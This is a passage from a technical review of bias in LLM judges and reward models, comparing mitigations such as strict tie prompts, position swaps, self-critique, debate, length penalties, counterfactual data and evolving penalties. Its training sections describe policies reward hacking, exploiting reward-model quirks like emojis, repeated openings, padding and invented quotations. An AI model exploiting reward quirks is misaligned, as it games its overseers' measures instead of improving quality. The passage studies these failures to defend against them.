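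Zhao and colleagues describe the 50.5% as wins for the worse answer, but people rarely saw a difference between the answers in those pairs, so the figure mostly shows GPT-5.5 picking a winner when it should have called a tie.

The collapse at level 4 follows from the instruction, which tells the judge to call a tie even when one answer has better reasoning. Level 3 is more informative because it lets the judge use reasoning and support to break ties. At that level, Claude still called ties in 28.5% of its verdicts and DeepSeek in 21%. These ties rarely matched human uncertainty. Claude called a tie on 42 of the 100 moderate pairs, but only about five of those had a human tie label.

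The mildest warning did best in this table. It eliminated cited wins on the slight gaps for all three judges, which lost at most three points on the moderate gaps. The warning level at which a judge starts to miss real differences also depends on the task. On 50 pairs about financial reports, level 3 cut DeepSeek's correct choices to 46%, while Claude still chose correctly on 94%.

A team that tests its warning only on equivalent pairs and clear-error pairs could miss this loss. A judge that compares only the final answers will spot a wrong one and will correctly call equivalent pairs ties. It fails only when both final answers are right and one has better support. The three judges chose correctly in 93% to 98% of clear-error pairs, in a check that used a two-step method instead of the strictest prompt.

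In the graded pairs, the plain answer is always the better one, so a judge that had become biased against citations would score perfectly. Adding pairs in which the answer with citations has the better reasoning would reveal this bias.

### Removing the citations before judging

The same two-step method recovers most of the lost choices. The first call converts both answers into records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, the supporting facts, the links between them and any missing support. It leaves out source titles and citation markers. The second call compares only the records.

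With this method, the three commercial judges chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of moderate pairs, and two open-weight judges did so in 96.5% and 98.5%. The commercial judges also rated all the equivalent general-knowledge pairs as ties. The choice of fields matters, because an earlier version that preserved only what affected correctness could still lose differences in support.

The method costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the first call may do part of the judging. One of its fields lists missing support, which is what distinguishes the answers in a moderate pair, so if the first call fills in that field correctly, the second has little left to judge.

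The mildest warning scored 96.5% to 100% on the same pairs with one call, which makes the two-step method's advantage over the strictest prompt seem less impressive. It would be better for a team to try the mildest warning first, and to check it on equivalent pairs too.

### Strict prompts and position swaps

A position swap could multiply these ties, because a tie in either order is enough to cancel a correct choice. Suppose a strict prompt produces ties in a share t of calls and never picks the worse answer. If the same pairs tie in both orders, the swapped judge also ties on a share t of pairs. If the two calls are independent, the share is

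$$1-(1-t)^2 = 2t - t^2$$

and if no pair ties in both orders, it is 2t.

Zhao and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. At level 3, Claude called 57 ties in 200 verdicts, spread over 42 pairs. If the 42 are the pairs with a tie in at least one order, then 15 tied in both orders and 27 in only one, and a position swap would record all 42 as ties. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 33.

| Correct on moderate gaps | Plain, one call | Plain, swap | Level 3, one call | Level 3, swap | Interaction |
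|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 71.5% | 58% | −13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 99% | 79% | 67% | −11.5 |

Swapping the answer order does almost no harm with the plain prompt because the judges choose the same answer in both orders. The strict prompt makes the judges sometimes choose an answer in one order and call a tie in the other, and the swap then turns these verdicts into ties. The estimate depends on how the researchers counted tied pairs, so it is a prediction to test. Running both prompts with and without the swap on answer pairs with moderate, human-checked quality gaps would settle it.

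In a study of ordinary judging, *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare school texts in both orders and sorted the pairs by the gap between their human ratings. On one collection, GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict when the order changed for 34% of the pairs in the closest quarter and 4% in the most distant quarter. Swapping the order therefore adds most of its ties to closely rated pairs, where a cautious prompt is also likely to add them. If both add ties to the same pairs, the total may be no worse than with one mitigation. The effects add up when the prompt creates ties on pairs that the judge would otherwise have decided consistently.

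An instruction to reason step by step made Claude Sonnet 4 more decisive in Soumik's data, so the prediction applies only to prompts that discourage the judge from choosing.

Changing the tie rule could reverse the effect. If a choice in one call and a tie in the other counted as a choice, only 15 of Claude's pairs at level 3 would remain tied, and Claude would be right on 85%, more than with a single call. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes breaking ties using the probabilities that the judge assigns to a win, a tie and a loss.

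### When lost distinctions matter

Many ties are acceptable for some uses. In Brocai and Becker's experiment, Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict when the order of the texts changed in 78% of pairs on the same collection, while GPT-5.4 nano did so in 22%. Yet their rankings of 200 texts matched the human ranking almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Each text is compared many times, and the comparisons with much better or worse texts largely determine its place in the ranking. Close pairs matter more when the aim is to rank systems of similar quality.

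Ties do more damage when the judge has to pick one answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), at least two of the four candidates tied for the highest score 99% of the time, so the final choice depended largely on the tie-breaking rule. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it nearly always preferred one, and these comparisons recovered information missing from its separate scores.

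To detect this kind of damage, a team has to test whether the judge still responds to changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define two measures:

- S is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it.
- R is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should affect it.

A judge that always calls a tie has S = 1 and R = 0. Tests that only strip markdown or add padding measure S, so this useless judge would pass them all. Chen and colleagues had judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and found that judges with S of about 0.95 had R of only 0.32, meaning they responded to less than a third of the edits that should have changed the verdict.

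R and S have to be read together, because a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has R = 1. Moving a judge's threshold for changing its verdict also raises one measure and lowers the other. Chen and colleagues therefore ask each judge for a graded score, apply their own cut-offs and compare judges at similar values of S. Making the same comparison before and after a mitigation would show whether it removed a bias or only made the judge less responsive.

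The test data can be biased too. RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, tried to control for length by ensuring that the correct answers were no longer than the incorrect ones. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs, according to Chen and colleagues. A length penalty that overcorrects could raise a judge's score on that data.

### Side effects on other biases

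Soumik measured how each mitigation affected biases it didn't target. The table shows the signed verbosity score, which is positive when a judge prefers padded answers.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
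| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |

GPT-4o went from almost no verbosity bias to a preference for padding with both the reasoning prompt and the combined prompt. Over the 50 pairs, the longer answer won two fewer times than the shorter one at baseline, 13 more times with reasoning (a score of +0.26), and 14 more times with the combined prompt. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for a score of +0.26 extends up to about 0.27 on either side, so the size of the change is uncertain. But four of the five judges moved towards longer answers with each prompt.

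Reasoning alone, by contrast, reduced format bias for both Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini's score falling from 0.76 to 0.60. The combined set-up raised the scores again, to 0.74 for Gemini and 0.73 for Claude. This removed most of reasoning's benefit for Gemini and all of it for Claude, whose score ended slightly above its level with the plain prompt. The results don't show whether the rubric or the swap was responsible.

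The agreement figures did not show this. The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement more than any other judge's, even as Claude's slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones. GPT-4o's agreement hardly changed. Some of the features behind these biases may help predict the labels. Chen and colleagues' predictor, which used only surface features of the answers, matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could therefore raise its agreement on MT-Bench by relying more on length.

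### Warnings, self-critique and an external detector

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three mitigations across seven biases. The first adds a warning to the prompt that names the bias. In the second, self-critique, the judge checks its own verdict for that bias and then decides again. The third replaces the self-critique with feedback from RBD-8B, a smaller model that other researchers trained to detect bias.

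Each bias has its own 500 test items. The verbosity test measures how often the judge picks the correct solution to a math problem when the wrong one is longer. The position test measures how often the verdict stays the same when the answers swap places.

| Judge | Measure | Plain | Warning | Self-critique | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Verbosity accuracy | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
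| | Order consistency | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Verbosity accuracy | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| | Order consistency | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Verbosity accuracy | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| | Order consistency | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 60.4% |

The detector improved verbosity accuracy for all three judges but reduced their order consistency. Gemma gained 13 points in verbosity accuracy and lost 23 in order consistency. In the position test, the detector was meant to find and reduce position bias, so the lost consistency isn't a side effect of correcting for length.

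Unreliable feedback could explain this. If it reversed 22% of Gemma's verdicts at random, independently in each order, consistency would fall from 83.7% to about 60%. The detector also performed unevenly on biases it wasn't trained on. A team that adopted it after seeing only the verbosity result would have missed the damage.

Self-critique was safer than warnings. It improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, while warnings improved 13, left one unchanged and worsened seven, by at most 1.8 points. The warning about formatting slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges. Differences this small may be noise, since three very similar runs of Claude's self-critique gave order consistency of 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6%.

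Yin and colleagues leave combining the methods to future work, but their results on fake citations suggest what a test might find. Claude got 106 of 500 items wrong with the plain prompt. The warning corrected 62 of these errors but made about three correct verdicts wrong, while self-critique corrected 28 and introduced no new errors. In its self-critiques, Claude often identified a citation as fabricated but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

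If using both methods keeps all of these changes, accuracy will be between 90.6% and 96.2%. It will be 90.6%, the same as with the warning alone, if self-critique fixes only items that the warning also fixes, and 96.2% if it fixes entirely different ones. The two methods could also interfere, for instance if self-critique leads the judge to reverse verdicts that the warning had corrected.

Yin and colleagues gave Claude the definitions of all seven biases for its self-critique, without saying which one applied. Compared with naming the right bias, this lowered the score by 0.8 to 3 points on four biases and made no difference on the other three. For bandwagon bias, the tendency to follow a stated majority opinion, the score was one point lower than with the plain prompt. Covering more biases in one instruction seems to make it slightly less effective.

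### Debate between judges

Some set-ups have models argue about a verdict before settling it. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version in which one model judges, another criticises the verdict and the first then decides again. The prompt encourages the critic to disagree. The paper measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the order of the answers, padding one answer or adding a claim that most people prefer one of them.

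Consistency fell after the first round of debate for every pairing of judge and critic, on all four biases and both datasets. When DeepSeek-V3 debated itself on MT-Bench pairs, its consistency under reversed order fell from 82.1% to 71.5%. It recovered little or not at all after two more rounds.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as debate amplifying bias. The result could also be noise, because a debate involves several generated messages, any of which could change the verdict. Repeating the debate with an unchanged prompt would show how often the verdict changes by chance.

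*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found similar harm with a different debate setup. For a small Qwen model, debate raised the share of inconsistent verdicts from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones. Debate also made a larger Qwen model less consistent on easy pairs, but on hard pairs it reduced the share of inconsistent verdicts from 64.9% to 51.8%. Panels, in which the judges vote without debating, usually did slightly better than their best member.

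Ma and colleagues then gave the role of critic to a Qwen model modified with PINE, which changes how a model processes the order of its input so as to remove position bias. After three rounds, GPT-4o-mini's order consistency on MT-Bench reached 83.1%, compared with 79.3% without debate and 64.8% when it debated itself. Llama 3.3-70B reached 82.1%, barely above its 81.4% without debate, and on the second dataset it stayed 3.5 points below its starting level. Most of the improvement therefore came from avoiding the harm that debate had caused.

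The debiased model made little difference when it was one of several judges whose verdicts another model reviewed. The reviewing model did not favor the debiased model's verdicts over the others. The experiment covered only position bias, and the main comparisons include no debate with the same Qwen model without PINE, so some of the benefit may come from using a different critic rather than from PINE.

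## Combining filtering, penalties and random order in training

A bias that hardly matters on a fixed test set can grow in training, because the policy drifts towards whatever the judge or reward model over-rewards.

Most RLHF methods restrain the policy by charging it for departing from the starting model. If the charge has strength β, the policy that earns the most is

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

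where π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and R is the reward. Suppose 2% of the starting model's answers contain an emoji, and the reward model adds 0.4 points for it. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an emoji answer by e⁴, or about 55, if the answers are otherwise equally good. The share of emoji answers rises from 2% to 53%. On a test set with so few emoji answers, the same bonus would hardly affect accuracy.

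Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed this kind of growth. When they trained a counselling policy against a reward model, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A creative-writing policy eventually put the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. In both tasks, the reward kept rising while scores on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell.

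A policy can exploit only the judge biases that depend on features it controls, such as wording, length and formatting. It doesn't control whether its answer appears first, so position bias harms training in a different way and needs a different mitigation.

### Random order and random judges

Random order helps when a judge labels pairs of answers to train a reward model. For each pair, a program picks the order at random and records the judge's choice as the preferred answer. If one model's answers always came first, a judge that favours the first position would choose them too often, and the reward model could learn to favour that model's habits. Random order gives both answers the same chance of benefiting from the judge's bias.

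Randomizing answer order leaves format bias in place. Suppose a judge adds 1 to an answer's log-odds for coming first and 0.8 for using markdown, and compares two equally good answers, only one of which uses markdown. The markdown answer wins 86% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, or 65% on average. A judge with no position bias would pick it 69% of the time. The position errors also remain as noise in the individual labels, so the reward model needs more labels.

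Many reward models score one answer at a time, so there is no order to randomize. When a pairwise judge supplies the reward directly, random order can even make the reward worse. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each. If the judge compares every new answer with the same reference and always sees the new answer first, all the new answers get a similar bonus from their position, and the subtraction removes most of it. Random order would give the bonus to only some of them, so the subtraction would not remove it.

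A program can also pick a judge at random for each answer, which weakens any bias that the judges don't share. If one judge in three adds 0.6 points for an emoji, the average bonus is 0.2 points. In the example above, that would raise the share of emoji answers to 13%, compared with 89% if the biased judge did all the scoring.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 works on reducing bias in training. In one of them, Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models and got better answers than with a single one, according to a judge model. But habits that all the reward models rewarded, such as writing longer summaries, persisted.

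### Filtering and its cost

To filter preference data for length, a team drops pairs until the preferred answer is longer about as often as it is shorter.

The dropped pairs also contain information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which balancing cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13 on one dataset, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On another dataset, accuracy fell by 6.9 points though the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and the trained policy won only 44% of simulated comparisons with an ordinary policy.

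Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points when Bu and colleagues repeated the method on the first dataset. Their balanced policy still did badly against the ordinary policy, winning 25% of comparisons and losing 45% with GPT-4o as the judge. Its answers averaged 125 tokens (word pieces), down from 198 before this stage of training.

### Counterfactual pairs for several biases

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs instead of dropping them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used it against five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They started with pairs in which neither answer showed the bias. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add it, for instance by inserting technical terms, and they trained the reward model to prefer the original winner over the rewritten answer.

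To measure the effect, they made 100 pairs of answers per bias, in which one answer was a biased rewrite of the other, and collected three human judgements on each pair. The skew is how often a reward model scores the biased version higher. The results below are averages over four reward models. "Alone" means training on counterfactuals for that bias only, and "together" means one training run on counterfactuals for all three biases.

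| Bias | Skew before | Skew after, alone | Skew after, together | Fall in disagreement with people, alone | Fall in disagreement with people, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 44.9% | 45.2% | 3.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 21.7% | about 23% | 17.0 points | 15.1 points |
| Vagueness | about 61% | about 31% | 38.5% | 22.7 points | 17.9 points |

People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time and the one with more jargon 20.9% of the time. Joint training brought the preference for jargon close to the human level but left a gap of more than 11 points for length. Average scores on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%.

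Joint training kept nearly all of the improvement from separate training for length and jargon, and about three quarters of it for vagueness. The shortfall may come from less data, because the joint run used 500 counterfactuals per bias, while the separate runs used 1,000 for length and vagueness and 750 for jargon. It may also be noise, since the 95% intervals for the separate changes in skew extend 13 to 15 points either way.

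These figures don't show whether the gains add up, because each run was tested only for the bias it targeted. Training against length could also change how much a model favors jargon. A test of additivity would measure all three biases after every run.

The joint run also left out the two biases on which the method had done worst. Training against lists raised disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%, and training against flattery raised it from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery less than people did. Overcorrection is likely with this design because the biased answer loses in every pair, so the model learns to penalize the feature rather than ignore it.

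### Removing bias inside the reward model

Another approach changes what the reward model represents. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a second, smaller network to guess a bias attribute, such as which answer is longer, from the reward model's internal representation of a pair. The reward model learns to predict human choices while making that guess harder. In symbols, it maximizes

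$$I(\text{preference};\,\text{answers})-\lambda\, I(\text{preference};\,\text{bias attribute})$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It catches patterns that a correlation misses. A reward model that favours medium-length answers over both short and long ones could have no linear correlation with length and still depend on it heavily. Li and colleagues apply the method to length, flattery and format. In their survey, Lamparth and colleagues say that the evidence for it mixes the removal of bias with general improvement on tasks.

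Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, present CIRM, a method for debiasing reward models without retraining them. It targets five features of presentation: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. The authors run 500 examples through a reward model and find the neurons whose activity tracks each feature most closely. When the model scores new answers, they hold those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values.

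They then had the reward model pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and trained policies on these pairs with DPO, which learns directly from preferences. The table shows the results for a Llama policy on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline.

| Reward model | Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
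| GRM | None | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| | Length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
| | CIRM | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |
| FsfairX | None | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| | Length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| | CIRM | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

The length penalty gives the best length-adjusted win rate and the worst unadjusted one. CIRM improves both, but it was less reliable for a Gemma policy trained with GRM, whose unadjusted win rate fell from 57.2% to 56.6%. A model judge produced all these win rates, and Shinoda and colleagues note that it may share the biases under study.

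They also removed each of the five corrections in turn, using FsfairX. If the corrections were additive, the losses from removing each one would sum to the gain from using all five together. That gain is 1.7 points of length-controlled win rate, but the losses sum to 6.7. So either the corrections strongly reinforce one another or the differences are mostly noise.

Noise seems more likely. Removing the correction for exclamation marks, which involves only 100 of the model's 2.2 million neurons, lowers the score by 2.4 points, more than the whole joint gain. CIRM also barely changed FsfairX's preferences. FsfairX preferred the longer answer in 63.2% of pairs without CIRM and 63.4% with it.

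One result suggests that correcting for length alone may increase the use of exclamation marks. A Gemma policy trained with plain GRM used 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. It used 0.66 with the length penalty, 0.62 with another length correction, and 0.49 with CIRM. The penalty added about one mark in every six answers, but this increase didn't appear with FsfairX. It couldn't be predicted from the training data, where the length penalty had made GRM less likely to prefer the answer with more exclamation marks.

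### A length penalty in training

A penalty leaves the reward model alone and changes the number that the policy receives. Lamparth and colleagues tested one of the simplest kinds:

$$\tilde R = R-\lambda\cdot\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

After each answer, the program counts the tokens and subtracts the penalty from the reward R. With λ = 8, the penalty is four points smaller for an answer that is 50 tokens shorter. The penalty per token is the same for useful detail as for padding.

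Lamparth and colleagues trained the policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO for 600 steps, using four random seeds for each of λ = 0, 4 and 8 (12 runs). They then tested its general knowledge with multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and open-ended trivia questions (TriviaQA). For each trivia question, the policy also output an estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
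|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last row is the probability that the policy's stated confidence is higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one, so 0.5 would be no better than chance.

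The penalty shortened answers as intended, but at λ = 8 the policy was wrong more often and slightly more confident. The policy trained with λ = 0 did as well as the starting model, so ordinary training wasn't the cause. The policy showed no clear change in how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy traded length for confidence. Hedging takes up words, and earlier studies had found that reward models tend to score confident wording above hedged wording. They didn't check whether the reward came to depend more on confidence in their own runs. Most of the increase in calibration error comes from the 15-point fall in accuracy, and only four points come from higher confidence.

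The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 are too small to be conclusive. The penalty at λ = 4 cancelled the growth in length that training had caused. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which pushed answers well below their original length.

### Removal, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a mitigation by comparing a policy trained with it to one trained without it. The classification depends on whether true quality changes and whether any unwanted feature other than the targeted one changes.

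| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Another category is corrections whose results depend on the data used to fit them, for example on whether people or a judge supplied the labels.

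In the penalised runs, TriviaQA accuracy is the measure of true quality and stated confidence is an unwanted feature. The λ = 8 run counts as harmful substitution because accuracy fell while confidence rose four points. If confidence had stayed level, the same fall in accuracy would count as overcorrection.

A simplified version of their proof shows why scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish these outcomes. Each answer has three features (length, confidence and quality), and the reward is their sum. The mitigation removes length from the sum. In the starting policy's answers, the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Length has a correlation of r_c with confidence and r_q with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Removing length changes the trained policy's averages by

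$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{r_c}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{r_q}{\beta}$$

A reward for length also increases whatever tends to accompany length, so removing the reward takes that increase away. With β = 1, four starting policies give four outcomes:

| r_c | r_q | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
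| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting policy. They all use the same reward model, mitigation and test set, so any score computed from the test set is the same in every row, even one that uses the true quality of every answer.

The third row counts as substitution even though confidence falls, because the definition includes any change in another unwanted feature. That is broader than the usual meaning, which is that a policy exploits a new weakness. Confidence would rise only if shorter answers tended to be more confident. For example, if r_c were −0.5, removing the reward for length would raise confidence by 0.5.

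Accuracy on a test set also does not reflect changes in the scale of rewards. If a correction halves every reward, the ranking of answers stays the same, but the policy behaves as if β had doubled. When the test answers come from the starting policy, a team can partly work around the main problem by reweighting them to estimate what the trained policy would do. The estimate is poor if training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

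### What published corrections look like under this test

Lamparth and colleagues re-examined two length corrections with five reward models. As a simple substitute for training, they used each model to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. One correction estimates the average effect of length across all the data and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

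But a reward model choosing among answers compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. In length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected choices, the corrected choices won significantly less than half the time for two reward models and significantly more than half the time for two others. With one reward model, accuracy on grade-school math fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

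Shinoda and colleagues used the same correction, and their average result hid two large, opposite changes. On RM-Bench, the correction left FsfairX's overall accuracy at 71.3%, but it reversed the model's preference for elaborate style instead of removing it. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the correct answer had the plainer style, and fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style.

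None of the 30 works in the survey reports enough to establish a successful mitigation by Lamparth and colleagues' standard. In five of them, including the two corrections that Lamparth and colleagues re-examined, quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve report better policies but don't track a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen don't isolate the mitigation's effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 measures the trained policy's confidence.

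This doesn't mean the methods fail, since contaminated success may be enough for a team that only wants answers people prefer. A weakness of the standard is that, by default, it treats a statistically insignificant change in another feature as no change. An equivalence test would be safer.

For new methods, Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the answers a policy produces, either after a short training run or by picking the best of many samples. The measurements should include at least length, confidence and flattery, and cover two starting models from different families.

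### Penalising several features at once

In the three-feature example, the effects of separate mitigations add exactly, because the policy's averages shift in proportion to the reward. A mitigation can still lower quality. If removing the reward for length raises quality by 0.5 and removing the reward for confidence lowers it by 0.3, doing both raises it by only 0.2. With real policies, the effects may not add exactly.

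Filtering and penalties can also correct the same bias twice. Suppose a reward model adds 0.6 points per 100 tokens of padding, and a penalty of 0.6 cancels this. If filtering alone cuts the bonus to 0.2, using both leaves a net penalty of 0.4, and the policy learns to write answers that are too short. The penalty has to be set after filtering, using the reward model trained on the filtered data.

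Something like this may already happen in practice. Lamparth and colleagues say that recent reward models sometimes favour short answers because their developers corrected the training data for length. One of the five reward models they tested favoured short answers before they applied any length correction, and it was the only one that did worse with both of their corrections. The answers it chose with each correction won 46.2% and 48.7% of comparisons against the answers it chose without correction. Simple overshoot can't explain the first figure, because that correction brought the model's length preference closer to zero.

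They advise considering the order of combined corrections, which can matter in training as it does for score corrections in evaluation. Order makes no difference if the corrections are linear and their sizes come from one joint regression, but it can if a team mixes different types of correction. They also advise considering that features can be linked for good reasons, so removing length and confidence together may also remove information about quality that both carry.

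However many features a team penalises, the policy may still exploit another. An outside audit of the reward model used in the penalised runs tested 17 suspected quirks and found ten that the model rewarded but a strong judge marked down, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A team can therefore claim only that it found no substitution among the features it measured.

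### Adding penalties as new habits appear

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, extends the list during training. It works in four steps:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, with their rewards, and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour.
2. It writes at most one new penalty, which must have evidence from at least two prompts. A second check discards the penalty if an existing one already covers the habit.
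3. A smaller judge checks every new answer against the active penalties, and each match costs 0.5 points.
4. When no sampled answer triggers a penalty any longer, the program removes it.

The duplicate check matters for additivity. All matching penalties are added together, so without the check, a habit with two descriptions would be penalized twice.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each task. MindEval tests counselling conversations, and EQ-Bench tests creative writing.

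| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The final counselling score is 0.43 higher with penalties than in the baseline run, which had been declining for some time by then. Stopping the baseline at its best point would have given 3.69, only 0.11 below the final score with penalties. But a team would need a reliable outside measure to know when to stop, and with penalties the score declines much less as training continues.

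About half of the counselling gain late in training came from one of MindEval's five categories, the quality of communication specific to AI. That score rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while clinical accuracy rose from 3.54 to 3.73. This would make sense if the penalties mainly removed repetitive phrasing. By the end of training, more than 90% of replies from the policy without penalties showed at least one of the 20 habits Dynalize had found, and the average was over four per reply. With penalties, the average was below two.

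Dynalize examines the policy's own answers, so it can catch habits that no fixed test set covers. But it catches only what the language model detects, and the judge that applies the penalties may have biases that the policy can learn to exploit. Baldo and colleagues treat the benchmark scores as an estimate of quality, but the scores don't measure whether people seeking counselling would prefer the new replies.

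They also combined penalties with a change to the data, retraining the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found. Retraining alone didn't stop the policy from exploiting the reward model, and adding penalties still improved the results, so the two methods don't overlap completely.

### Testing the full combination with people

Human comparisons of trained policies can reveal gains that don't show up in a reward model's accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which extra training on contrasting instructions changed a reward model's accuracy by at most one point, but human raters found the resulting policy more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%. In another experiment, a small extra model absorbed the length bias while the reward model was learning, and the researchers discarded the extra model before training the policy. People preferred the new policy to the ordinary one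 57.5% of the time, and GPT-4 did 59.6% of the time, counting ties as half. Each experiment tested only one mitigation.

No experiment described here used human comparisons to evaluate policies trained with every combination of filtering, penalties and random order. Testing all eight combinations with four seeds each would take 32 training runs. It would also take more human labels than testing judges, because people would have to compare the new answers that each trained policy generates.

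Differences between training runs make interactions hard to detect. If the errors are independent and similar in size, an interaction's 95% interval is about twice as wide as a single score's. With four seeds, the interaction's margin of error would be about ±23 points if every set-up varied as much as the TriviaQA results at λ = 8, and about ±5 points if every set-up varied as much as those at λ = 0.

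A team could first test the combinations by selecting answers, which takes less compute than training policies. It would train four reward models, with and without filtering and with labels from a fixed or a random order. Each model would score the same pool of answers, with and without a penalty, and people would compare the selected answers where they differ. This covers all eight combinations. However, it can only find habits that the starting model already shows, so it could miss habits that develop during training. The counselling model, for example, almost never began a reply with "Okay" before training.

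## Checking whether gains transfer to other tasks and judges

A mitigation that helps one judge with one kind of task may do nothing, or do harm, when a team gives the judge a new task, replaces the judge with another model, encounters a bias the mitigation wasn't designed for, or moves from the examples used for tuning to new ones. A mitigation can still help after one of these changes but not another, so each change needs its own check.

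### Pairs with a clear winner

Soumik ran the same five set-ups on 200 pairs from LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark. In each pair, one answer is clearly better, but the other has features that make it look good. The table shows how much agreement changed, in percentage points.

| Judge | Baseline | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Sum | Combined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | −7.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 | −7.0 | 0.0 |
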